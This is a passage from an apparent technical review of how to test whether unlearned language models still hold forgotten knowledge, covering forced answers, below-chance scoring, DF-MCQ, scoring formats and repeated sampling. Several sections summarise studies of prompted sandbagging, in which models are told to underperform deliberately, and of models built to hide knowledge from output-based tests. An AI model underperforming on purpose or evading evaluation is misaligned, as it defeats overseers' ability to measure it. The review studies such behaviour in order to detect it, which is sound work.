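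An evaluator has to compare a model's refusals and forced answers question by question to find out whether it refused questions it could have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, to find out how well ordinary models refuse when they lack an answer. They did not test unlearned models.

In the first pass, the model may answer each question or reply that it cannot. An AI judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal. In the second pass, the researchers repeat only the questions the model refused. The prompt now includes ten worked examples, all with answers, and the instruction "You always give an answer". Each question then falls into one of four groups, based on whether the model refused it at first and whether its final answer was correct.

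Pan and colleagues compute a Refusal Index from these four counts. They define it as Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

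Each question gets only one reply per pass, so the researchers can't measure these probabilities directly. They instead assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which together follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score exceeds one threshold and errs when the error score exceeds another. The overall refusal and error rates determine the thresholds. The researchers then find the ρ that makes the four counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

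Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, they varied the first prompt to make models more or less cautious. For the five models they report in detail, the refusal rate varied by 39% of its average and the index by 9% of its average. A prompt can easily change how often a model refuses without improving its choice of what to refuse, which resembles the result for yes-bias. Ordinary models were far from perfect on the index, and five of them averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

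The second pass could help with an unlearned model such as the invented Model A from earlier, which answered 12 of 100 open questions correctly, got 18 wrong and refused 70. Suppose it now has to answer the 70 refused questions and gets 42 right:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 12 | 18 |
| Refused, then forced to answer | 42 | 28 |

The model can answer 54 of the 100 questions correctly. It is right on 60% of those it refused and only 40% of those it answered freely, so the Refusal Index is negative, at about −0.29. This pattern would suggest that training had made the model refuse questions on subjects it had knowledge of.

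The retrained model might also answer some of the 70 questions correctly, so the unlearned model's 42 correct answers don't measure residual knowledge on their own. If the retrained model got 6 right, the unlearned model's advantage would be 36 answers. If the questions were yes-or-no, the retrained model would get about 35 right by guessing, and the advantage would shrink to 7. Guessing on 70 yes-or-no questions would produce 42 or more correct answers about 6% of the time. The retrained model has to be given the same 70 questions and the same instruction, since the refused questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

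The Refusal Index does not measure residual knowledge. A retrained model that invents answers to everything could have a low index and know nothing about the forget set. If an unlearned model refuses every question, its refusals don't vary and so can't be correlated with errors, and the evaluator would have to add questions from the retain set. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index needs large datasets and may not suit safety refusals, which would include many trained replies like "I can't help with that."

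Their scoring counts any refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer. This does little harm with ordinary models, because most rarely refuse under that instruction. But an unlearned model may keep refusing, and counting those refusals as errors would again treat refusal as proof of missing knowledge. An evaluator should report them separately instead.

### Scores below chance

A score well below chance can be evidence of knowledge. Psychologists use this idea to test people who claim memory loss. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a version in which criminal defendants answer questions about a crime by choosing between a correct detail and a plausible false one. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right, while someone who is pretending may avoid the correct details and get far fewer. On 100 such questions, a guesser would score 40 or less only about 3% of the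 time, so a lower score suggests that the person can recognise the right answers.

Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that, in laboratory studies, forced-choice tests detect 40% to 60% of people who are pretending and clear about 95% of those who are not. Roughly 40% of pretenders choose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

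Some clinical tests avoid this problem by using a standard other than chance. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 drawings and later have to recognise them. The test is so easy that patients with real brain disorders do well, so a score below 45 counts as a sign of pretending, even though guessing would give about 25. People are compared with real patients, and an unlearning test should similarly compare a model with one that never saw the forget set.

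In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical method on language models that had not undergone unlearning. Three small models answered ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with 500 questions per subject. One prompt told the models to deliberately underperform, as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below the chance level of 0.10, and the lowest accuracy was 0.156.

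Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. When they were told instead to pick the answer least likely to be correct, seven of their eight scores fell below 0.10. The lowest was 0.024, for Qwen in economics, or about 4 right answers out of 167 where guessing would give about 17. Cacioli concludes that these models can avoid correct answers but do not do so when told simply to underperform.

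The below-chance scores show that the models used the content of the questions, but not that they retained knowledge of the right answers. With ten options, a model can avoid the right one by picking any option that is clearly wrong. In a yes-or-no test, identifying the wrong answer also identifies the right one, so below-chance scores there are much stronger evidence of knowledge.

Unlearning can push a model's score below chance even without an instruction to avoid the answer, because many methods directly lower the probability of the correct reply. The 15.83% score on four-option questions described earlier may be an example. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it. That makes sense if the model can no longer recognise the material, but not if it has learned to avoid it.

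### Why a chance-level score does not prove ignorance

People who mix right and wrong answers show most clearly that someone can score at chance and still know the answers. Orthey and colleagues asked students with normal colour vision to fake red-green blindness on a 100-question test, and analysed the 73 who said they had mixed their answers. In the standard version, the researchers could not tell these students from simulated guessers by the number of correct answers (AUC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). When the researchers then asked them to answer honestly, every student identified the green rectangle 20 times out of 20.

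A language model can score at chance without any such strategy. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B, the third model in Cacioli's study, mainly shifted its answers towards the letters E and F. Cacioli (2026) then moved the options to different letters in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. The model still chose E about half the time. It answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the correct answer was at E, and 4.3% when it was at A.

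In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli told the same model to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. It chose the letter I on 99.9% of 2,000 questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance, because I was the correct answer to about a tenth of them. With an ordinary instruction, it had scored 38.4% on the same questions. The model also chose I every time when the prompt asked for a letter but contained no question, so its replies reflected a default rather than what it knew.

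These were temporary effects of a prompt, and an ordinary instruction undid them. With an unlearned model, the evaluator may not know which instruction would bring out the knowledge, or whether any would. But a refusal-trained model given an unfamiliar format instruction could plausibly default to one letter in the same way. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often the model chooses each letter and by changing which letter is correct. Letter preferences matter even more if one option is "I don't know".

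Even a model that chooses each answer equally often can score at chance because high accuracy on some questions offsets low accuracy on others. If it gets 80% of one half of a yes-or-no test right and 20% of the other half, its total is 50%. Separate scores for each topic, or for facts that the training did and did not cover, would reveal the difference. Statistical tests of the pattern of answers can also help somewhat. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that such a test caught models that underperformed on selected questions but mostly missed those that underperformed on all of them.

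The knowledge may also remain in the weights without affecting the answer to any prompt the evaluator tries. RMU, for example, could leave stored facts intact but unusable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 40 questions, the RMU model's recovery was more than ten times the retrained model's, which is consistent with this.

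## A worked case: "You must answer Yes or No"

In November 2025, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Sun and colleagues presented a test that used the instruction "You must answer Yes or No". They wanted to show that their method, DF-MCQ, removes facts about a person, whereas an existing method, WHP+, only hides them. After DF-MCQ, the model refused nearly every open question about the people targeted for unlearning, so the researchers had to force answers to test for remaining knowledge.

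The people came from WPU, a set of questions about 100 real but little-known individuals, including Wilhelm Wattenbach. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it from Wikipedia for *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. They used GPT-4 to write the questions and kept only those that Llama2-7B-chat could answer, so that there would be knowledge to unlearn. Sun and colleagues used ten of these people, grouped into five pairs. They trained a separate unlearned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each pair and reported averages over the five copies.

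### Adding false facts or flattening the answers

Sun and colleagues picture a model's knowledge as a network in which a link joins Wattenbach to Rantzau. Obfuscation adds links to wrong places and leaves the link to Rantzau intact. They expect an obfuscated model to answer open questions wrongly but to recover Rantzau when a question rules out the wrong places. Removal would cut the link, and the model should then be as uncertain as one that never learned the fact.

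WHP+ is the paper's example of obfuscation. The original model writes passages about unrelated people, and software records the probabilities the model gave to each token. The software then puts Wattenbach's name into those passages and trains the model to reproduce the recorded probabilities. As a result, the model attributes details of other people's lives to Wattenbach.

DF-MCQ stands for distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions. The model writes 20 passages about the person, and a language model turns these into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to know the correct answers, because the training treats all the options alike. For each question X, the loss is:

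L = KL( P(c | X) ‖ U ) = ln C − H(P)

Here P(c | X) is the probability the model gives to each answer letter c, U is the flat distribution over the C letters, and H is entropy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the target U is flat, the divergence equals the maximum possible entropy minus the model's entropy, so lowering this loss raises the entropy. With five options the maximum is 1.61. The original model's average entropy on the researchers' test questions was 0.18, which gives a loss of 1.43.

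A model could also reach zero loss by flattening its answer probabilities on every question. To prevent this, each training batch contains an equal number of questions about celebrities, on which the model has to stay close to its original probabilities. Training takes about 15 minutes per pair of people on one graphics processor.

### Refusals without refusal training

The researchers first asked open questions. "Related topics" in the table are other subjects mentioned on the Wikipedia pages of the people the model was meant to forget, such as the location of Rantzau.

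| Model | Overlap with correct answers, forgotten people | Refusals, forgotten people | Overlap with correct answers, related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.04 | 0% | 59.62 |
| NPO | 35.23 | 0% | 53.85 |
| WHP+ | 21.01 | 9.23% | 55.65 |
| DF-MCQ | 10.70 | 92.72% | 60.53 |

The WHP+ model gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Italian historian, and placed the village of Rantzau in the state of New York. The DF-MCQ model responded that it couldn't find any information on Varchi, and it correctly placed Rantzau in Schleswig-Holstein.

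At the end of each pass through the training data, Sun and colleagues asked the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate so that it would refuse. The 92.72% refusal rate is therefore not an independent result. They did find that some learning rate produces refusals even though the training data contains none. On Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate reached 88.17% only after they let the training change more parameters.

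WHP+ can also produce many refusals. In one comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, it rejected 82% of questions about forgotten people. Their full method, which averages the predictions for 20 replacement names instead of using one, rejected over 90%. Neither model was trained to refuse. They attribute the full method's higher rate to the averaging, which flattens the model's predictions. So flattening can apparently lead to refusals in more than one way.

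In principle, it can do so without removing facts. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, shifted the activations of Gemma-4-12B along a single direction that tracks how familiar a name is. Refusals of questions about well-known names rose from 24% to 100%, with no change to the weights. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had earlier made a model refuse to answer when asked about a famous basketball player by activating an internal feature for unknown names. DF-MCQ may have had a similar effect on Wattenbach's name. The unlearned model typically replies that it can find no such person, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, the birthplace could still be in the weights.

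### The forced answers

Sun and colleagues rewrote the open questions as yes-or-no questions, each suggesting one answer. Twenty-three suggest the true answer, 291 suggest a false answer taken from WHP+'s training passages, and 231 suggest a false answer that does not appear there. DF-MCQ tended to refuse these questions too, so Sun and colleagues added an instruction to answer yes or no.

They report accuracy. The correct answer to a false suggestion is always "No", so if the model always answered "Yes" or "No", the rate of yes answers is 100% minus the accuracy.

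| | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to true answers | 100% | 100% | 77.60% |
| Yes to false answers from WHP+'s training | 30.44% | 100% | 58.10% |
| Yes to other false answers | 47.72% | 100% | 65.54% |
| Discrimination, answers from WHP+'s training | 69.6 points | 0 | 19.5 points |
| Discrimination, other false answers | 52.3 points | 0 | 12.1 points |

After DF-MCQ, the model also answered yes to well over half of the false answers, with accuracies of just 41.90% and 34.46%, so the 77.60% alone does not show that most of the knowledge remained. The model's discrimination, the difference between its yes rates for true and false answers, is about a quarter of the original model's.

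The researchers then tried two other sets of false answers, because the ones above came from a rival method's training data. One set was the wrong options from DF-MCQ's own training questions, and the other was new false answers from outside the training. Accuracy was 25.47% on the first set and 30.56% on the second, so the model said yes 74.53% and 69.44% of the time. Subtracting these rates from the same 77.60% gives a lower discrimination of 3.1 and 8.2 points.

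### Knowledge, guesses or noise

All four discrimination figures depend on the same 23 true statements. The usual standard error for a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 8.7 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this formula are too narrow for small tests and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For DF-MCQ's yes rate on true answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 57% to 90%. All of its yes rates on false answers fall within that range.

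The usual formula doesn't work for the original model's 100%, because it gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval for 23 correct answers out of 23 starts at 86%.

Even with the simple formula, the 19.5-point and 12.1-point gaps each have a margin of about 18 points either way. The smaller gap is therefore compatible with anything from no discrimination to more than half of the original model's discrimination. The true margins are probably wider, because the 23 statements concern only ten people, and a model that retains one fact about a person is more likely to retain another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error.

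Guessing from names might explain why discrimination fell when the false answers changed. WHP+'s passages describe unrelated people, so they supply false answers that the name alone makes unlikely, such as New York City for a Renaissance Italian. The wrong options in DF-MCQ's questions were meant to compete with the right answer to the same question, so they are presumably harder to rule out. A model that had lost the facts but could still guess from a name would do better on the false answers from WHP+, as DF-MCQ did. Noise in the 23 true statements can't explain the drop, because both calculations use the same 77.60%.

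The training itself could have had the same effect. It taught the model to treat the wrong options as no worse than the right one, which might have made it more likely to accept them. But that wouldn't explain the low figure of 8.2 points on answers outside the training. In my reading of the figures' margins, either guesses and noise or a modest amount of surviving knowledge would be enough to explain DF-MCQ's results.

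### A model that always answers yes

The WHP+ model accepted both the false answers it was trained on and the others, though it should have rejected the others if WHP+ had simply added links. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut of saying yes whenever the person's name appears. The model did not answer yes to everything about other people. The shortcut grew stronger with more training passages and higher learning rates. Across these settings, the yes rate had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the method suppressed correct answers to open questions, so settings that protected privacy better also tended to make the yes-or-no test less informative.

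The model always preferred yes, so its discrimination was zero, but its average entropy was slightly lower on true answers (0.43) than on the two sets of false ones (0.46 and 0.48). Because it always preferred yes, lower entropy means a higher probability of yes, roughly 0.85 against 0.83 and 0.81. These differences are too small to prove anything with 23 true statements, but an evaluator who records only the preferred answer would miss them.

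The results differed on multiple-choice questions. Each of the 238 questions offered the true answer, one false answer from WHP+'s training and three other false answers, so guessing would score 20%.

| Pair of people | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.75% | 40.58% | 15.94% |
| 2 | 72.50% | 32.50% | 12.50% |
| 3 | 57.35% | 20.59% | 22.06% |
| 4 | 100.00% | 18.18% | 18.18% |
| 5 | 48.72% | 71.79% | 25.64% |
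| Average | 74.26% | 36.73% | 18.86% |

The WHP+ model scored well above chance when choosing among five places, which it could not have done just by always saying yes. A forced yes-or-no test can therefore miss knowledge that a test in another format detects. The original model also did worse on yes-or-no questions. On related topics, which nobody had tried to remove, it got 76.73% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 45.00% of the yes-or-no questions.

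The 36.73% figure probably overstates how much knowledge WHP+ left in the model. On the fifth pair, the WHP+ model scored 23 points higher than the original, and training on passages about unrelated people is unlikely to have taught it true facts about these two. Without that pair, the average is 28%. The 238 questions also appear to reuse the same couple of dozen true answers with different wrong options, so they provide much less evidence than 238 independent questions would.

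### Whether DF-MCQ removed the knowledge

Sun and colleagues conclude that DF-MCQ achieves true unlearning. The evidence that looks strongest is the model's multiple-choice accuracy of 18.86% and entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five options. But the training loss is the maximum entropy minus the model's entropy, so this test mostly shows that the training carried over to new questions of the same type. A model that had learned to give every letter the same probability whenever Wattenbach's name appeared would get the same result even if it still stored the birthplace.

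The researchers argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for a model to flatten its answers. They don't test this directly, and their own work on WHP+ shows a model finding an easier way. They also note that DF-MCQ's flat answers depend mainly on the target person, not the question type. This rules out a model that flattens its answers to every multiple-choice question, but a model reacting to the person's name would produce the same pattern. The effect also isn't fully confined to the target person. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related topics fell from 76.73% to 63.19%, compared with 73.08% for WHP+.

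Forgetting may not produce a perfectly flat distribution. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to stand in for knowledge a model never had. The model's entropy was much higher on these than on facts it had memorised, but that does not mean it was maximal. On TOFU, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over many names made a model's predictions flatter than the retrained model's, and that using a single name brought them closer. DF-MCQ's model shows no preference among lettered options, not even the preference that Wattenbach's German name would suggest.

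Scoring a method on the kind of material it trained on can be badly misleading. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained small models on invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those facts. Some unlearned models matched the reference well on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than it would have been for facts they had never learned, so much of the knowledge remained. Yang and Yeung did not test DF-MCQ.

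The yes-or-no test is better evidence because DF-MCQ did not train on that format. The low discrimination on this test supports the claim of forgetting, though that figure has the wide margins described above. Entropy on true answers was also high, at 0.65 out of a maximum of 0.69, but as explained earlier, a model can have entropy that high and still be perfectly accurate.

Sun and colleagues say they added the instruction because DF-MCQ tended to refuse, but they don't make clear whether the original model and WHP+ received it too. If only DF-MCQ did, some of the difference in yes rates could come from the prompt. They also don't report how much probability DF-MCQ gave to "Yes" and "No" before rescaling, or whether it ever refused despite the instruction.

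### Controls that would settle it

The easiest control is to ask every model the same questions with and without the instruction, and to report the total probability of the two permitted answers each time. The original model should also answer questions about invented people in both formats. Its yes rate and entropy on those questions would show how a model behaves when it has no knowledge of the person, which is a better baseline than assuming an even split between yes and no.

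The test needs more true statements, each paired with a false one that is equally plausible for someone of that name. An evaluator would need roughly 215 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 12 points, and more if answers about the same person tend to agree. WPU could supply these statements, since it has 476 questions about its 100 people. Scoring the probability of yes, not only the model's preferred answer, would keep a strong yes-bias from hiding a difference.

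Running the test on the refusal-trained control described earlier, a copy of the original model with its knowledge intact, would show whether the test can detect knowledge at all.

The most important comparison is with a model that never learned the facts. Nobody can retrain Llama without Wattenbach, but researchers can follow Yang and Yeung's approach and teach one copy of a model about two sets of invented people and another copy about only the set to be retained. They would then apply DF-MCQ to the first copy. If it still did better than the second on forced questions, the difference would be residual knowledge. Researchers would need several copies trained only on the retained set, because Yang and Yeung found that repeating the same training changed the loss on individual facts, by at most 0.93 nats for 90% of them.

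They also propose a test that doesn't need a retrained model. It measures how far the unlearned model's loss on each forgotten fact has moved from its value before the model learned anything, does the same for facts the model never learned, and compares the two groups by rank. With only four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, even a perfect separation would occur by chance 1 time in 70, which is too weak for screening 20 candidate models at once. With 16 never-learned facts, the probability falls to 1 in 4,845. In their trials, the test flagged all 45 models that still had the knowledge and passed 44 of the 45 that had never had it.

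A model built to deceive can still pass tests that rely only on questions. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and lowered the raw scores of the correct answers, and 12 of 45 passed every test based on the models' outputs. An evaluator with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder on each layer's activations to write out whatever content they hold, and finds that existing methods mostly stop a model from expressing sensitive content without erasing it from those activations. To show that knowledge remains after DF-MCQ, such a decoder would have to recover facts that were absent from its own training, and recover them better than it does from a model that never learned them.

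## When answer formats disagree about the same model

In Sun and colleagues' tests, the WHP+ model could not separate true answers from false ones when it had to say yes or no, yet it scored above chance when it chose among five options. Those tests used different questions, but results can also conflict on a single question because evaluators can decide in several ways which answer a model gave.

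### Three ways to score one question

Let q be a question alone, such as "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?", and let p be the full multiple-choice prompt, which adds the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". Feng and colleagues compare three scoring rules. In the formulas, "arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value.

Scoring by letter takes the option letter with the highest probability of coming next:

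arg max P(ℓ | p), where ℓ is A, B, C or D

Scoring by text leaves out the letters and compares how probable the wording of each answer is after the question:

arg max (1/|a|) × log P(a | q), where a is one of the four answers

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it keeps long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens.

In scoring by generation, the model writes a reply of its own and the evaluator checks whether it gives the right answer. Each token y is the most probable one after everything before it:

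yₜ = arg max P(v | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where v is any token in the vocabulary

The three rules can pick three different answers. Suppose that "Berlin" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and that "Rantzau" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. Berlin is about seven times as probable as Rantzau overall, so the model writes Berlin if it answers freely. But text scoring picks Rantzau, because its average log probability per token is −1.05, compared with −1.20 for Berlin. If option A is Vienna and the model tends to choose A when unsure, letter scoring picks Vienna.

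Feng and colleagues found a large gap between answer formats on WMDP's biology questions. They put an automatically found string of tokens before every question to draw out answers that unlearning had suppressed. The unlearned model then got 53.9% right when scored by letter, much of the way back to the original model's 64.4%, but only 26.3% when scored by generation. They conclude that the prefix may mostly improve multiple-choice performance, so the higher score doesn't prove that the information is in the model.

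How to interpret the 26.3% score depends on whether the model saw the answer options. If it did, guessing would score about the same. If it had to produce each answer unaided, guesses would almost never be right, and 26.3% would suggest that a good deal of knowledge had survived. The paper's main text describes open-ended generation, but the caption for the same result refers to the most probable text, where chance is 25%.

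The formats also disagreed after fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models on retained material, letter scores tended to return to the original model's level, but text scores did not, especially for models unlearned with NPO.

The format can even reverse the comparison between an unlearned model and the original. Feng and colleagues took 100 questions from each WMDP subject and measured how often a short added string, searched for separately for each question, was enough to produce the right answer. They defined success in three ways:

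| What counts as success | RMU compared with the original | NPO compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The correct letter beats the other three letters | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The correct letter beats every token in the vocabulary | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes out the correct answer | Lower in biology and cybersecurity | Higher |

NPO seems to have removed some knowledge by the first two measures and added some by the last. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model biology, so the last result probably has another cause. Perhaps a damaged model is easier to steer with an added string. The difference between the first two rows is easier to explain, because a model that has stopped replying with letters fails the second test even if it still ranks the four letters correctly.

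### Tests that supply the answer

Feng and colleagues also worry that a test may put into the model the information it is meant to detect. They estimate how much information a prefix of 100 tokens could hold. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits to specify, so specifying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, so in principle the prefix could contain those answers.

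But capacity alone doesn't show that it does. The search behind the 55% figure used fewer than ten questions, so the search could not have learned the other answers from them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to search for a prefix. When they gave the same prefix to the original model, which had not been trained on the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

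They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. The prefix might instead have helped the original model use what it already knew, or pick up clues in the options, such as answer length. A useful control would be a prefix found with the original model alone. If that prefix raised accuracy just as much, memorised answers could not be the reason.

The evidence that fine-tuning can supply information is clearer. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy also rose significantly on held-out questions about different authors. Learning facts about one invented person should not help a model answer questions about another, so the questions must share patterns that a model can learn. An evaluator who fine-tuned an unlearned model this way could see its score rise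 even if it had retained none of the knowledge it was meant to unlearn.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to a plain instruction such as "You must answer Yes or No." Nobody used the correct answers to find that wording, and it contains no facts about Wattenbach. But the accompanying question names Rantzau, so a yes is weaker evidence than a reply in which the model produces the name itself.

Evaluators can also introduce information into the result by trying several wordings of the instructions and reporting the one that works best. On 100 balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that only guesses scores 50% on average. If an evaluator tried ten wordings and the model guessed independently each time, the best of the ten scores would average about 58%. Choosing the wording on one set of questions and reporting the score on another avoids this inflation.

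Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information a test could add, and that they report results for several formats side by side. They also point out that unlearning has failed if a model still reproduces a memorised text afterwards, but that the information may still be there even if the model doesn't reproduce the text.

### Offering "I don't know" as an option

Forced answers rule out refusal, but evaluators can also add a refusal to the options so that a model can decline without breaking the format. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The original Zephyr model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%.

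Reisizadeh and colleagues take the figure for NPO as a sign that unlearning went too far and made the model avoid the other four options, rather than as a sign that the model knows it has forgotten the material. Gu and colleagues tested that interpretation by changing the text of the fifth option from "I don't know" to "I like the weather in California". On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 71.01% of the time and the sentence about the weather 71.12% of the time, so the meaning of the option made almost no difference.

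Gu and colleagues list seven prompt layouts. Four label the options with the capitals A to E, and the other three use lowercase letters or words such as "alpha". NPO+SAM, a variant of NPO, chose "I don't know" 57.14% of the time, with a standard deviation of 49.49 percentage points across layouts. A model that chose it every time in four layouts and never in the other three would produce exactly those numbers. The model most likely just wrote "E" whenever E was available.

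Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options, so that the fifth one could appear under any letter. NPO's rate for "I don't know" was now 19.24%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The model may not have chosen at random, though, because one that always writes "E" would also land on "I don't know" 20% of the time.

The two sets of results look contradictory side by side:

| Model | "I don't know", scored by text | "I don't know", scored by letter, shuffled | Weather sentence, scored by letter, shuffled |
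|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4% | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| RMU | 62.5% | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| NPO | 94.2% | 19.24% | 17.65% |

The two results don't conflict, because the scoring rules differ. Gu and colleagues take the model's answer from the letter it writes, so a habit of writing "E" affects their result. Reisizadeh and colleagues rank the options by the probability of their wording, which makes the letter largely irrelevant but introduces another bias. Unlearning with NPO makes biological text less probable, so an ordinary sentence like "Sorry, I don't know the answer" can rank above options full of technical terms even if the model has no representation of its own ignorance. The weather sentence might rank first in the same way. Scoring it by its text would settle the matter, but neither team reports doing so.

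The original model seems to respond to the option's meaning. With the options shuffled, it chose "I don't know" nearly three times as often as the weather sentence. On Llama-3-8B, with the option always listed last, the refusal-trained IDK+AP model chose "I don't know" 9.77% of the time and the weather sentence 1.86% of the time. But the original Llama model chose "I don't know" slightly more often, at 12.14%. Refusal training made the model decline more open questions but did not make it more likely to select a refusal from a list.

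An evaluator can add a refusal option to test whether a model declines while still following the format, which a forced answer can't show. This test needs an irrelevant option as a control, and it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the refusal option. To find out, the evaluator could remove that option and repeat the questions on which the model chose it.

### Asking the same question many times

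An evaluator can also get past a refusal by sampling many replies to the same question. The invented model from earlier gave "I don't know" with probability 0.98 and Rantzau with probability 0.014. In 128 independent replies, Rantzau would appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.986¹²⁸, or 84%. The wrong answers Berlin and Geneva would each appear at least once with probabilities of 40% and 23%, respectively, so a single appearance of the right answer is weak evidence of remaining knowledge.

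Reisizadeh and colleagues built a measure on this idea. If S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k replies to the same question, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full leak, then:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, Sₖ) ]

This metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. When every score is 0 or 1, it is the probability that at least one reply leaks the answer. The researchers sampled n = 200 replies per question. If c of them leak, the estimate for k replies is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. This estimate varies less than one obtained by drawing k replies once and taking the score of the most revealing one.

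The researchers applied the measure to 400 questions about 20 of the fictional authors in TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and had another model judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. BLUR-NPO and LoUK in the table are other unlearning methods. RULE, the researchers' own method, samples replies during training and adds the ones that leak to the forget set.

| Model | Leaks with 1 reply | Leaks with 128 replies |
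|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is too strong. The retrained model in the last row, which had never seen the authors to be forgotten, still "leaked" 62.2% of the answers, presumably because some are easy to guess and the judge makes mistakes. At 128 replies, NPO leaked about 12 percentage points more than the retrained model, while BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked no more than it did. RULE leaked so much less that it must be suppressing even lucky guesses, which may be desirable but isn't what the retraining standard requires.

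A news question in the same study shows how such guesses arise. The correct answer was 669, the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave that answer in at least one of 64 replies.

Random sampling can change how often a model leaks the answers to individual questions, even when the average barely changes. When the NPO model always wrote its most probable token, it leaked the answers to 19.0% of the TOFU questions. With random sampling, the average leak rate was 20.5%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had been safe now leaked in 10.7% of replies, while those that had leaked before now did so in only 62.4%.

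How much additional replies revealed depended heavily on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 0.2, they revealed little on TOFU, even when randomness was otherwise high. With top-p at 1, the model could sample rare tokens, and one rare token can make the rest of an answer more likely. In two replies that leaked the price of a driving test, £45.50, the digit 4 had an average probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign. Once it had appeared, the next digit had a probability of 0.64 and the last one 0.86.

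Sampling, unlike a forced answer, can show how often an ordinary user would receive the fact. It supplies no candidate answer and, unlike Gu and colleagues' follow-up questions, doesn't challenge the first reply. But sampling is a poor fit for multiple choice. Random guessing among four letters would find the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, so it means little that RMU's score on WMDP rose with the number of replies. NPO's score stayed at 26% however many replies the researchers drew, as it would if the model gave the same letter each time it answered a given question.

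### Cutting the reasoning short

An evaluator can also get round a reasoning model's refusal by controlling how much the model writes before answering. Yoon and colleagues, who built R-TOFU, compared three modes. In the default mode, the evaluator does not restrict the model's reasoning. In ZeroThink, the evaluator supplies an empty block of reasoning, and in LessThink, the evaluator supplies a short statement that little thought is needed to answer.

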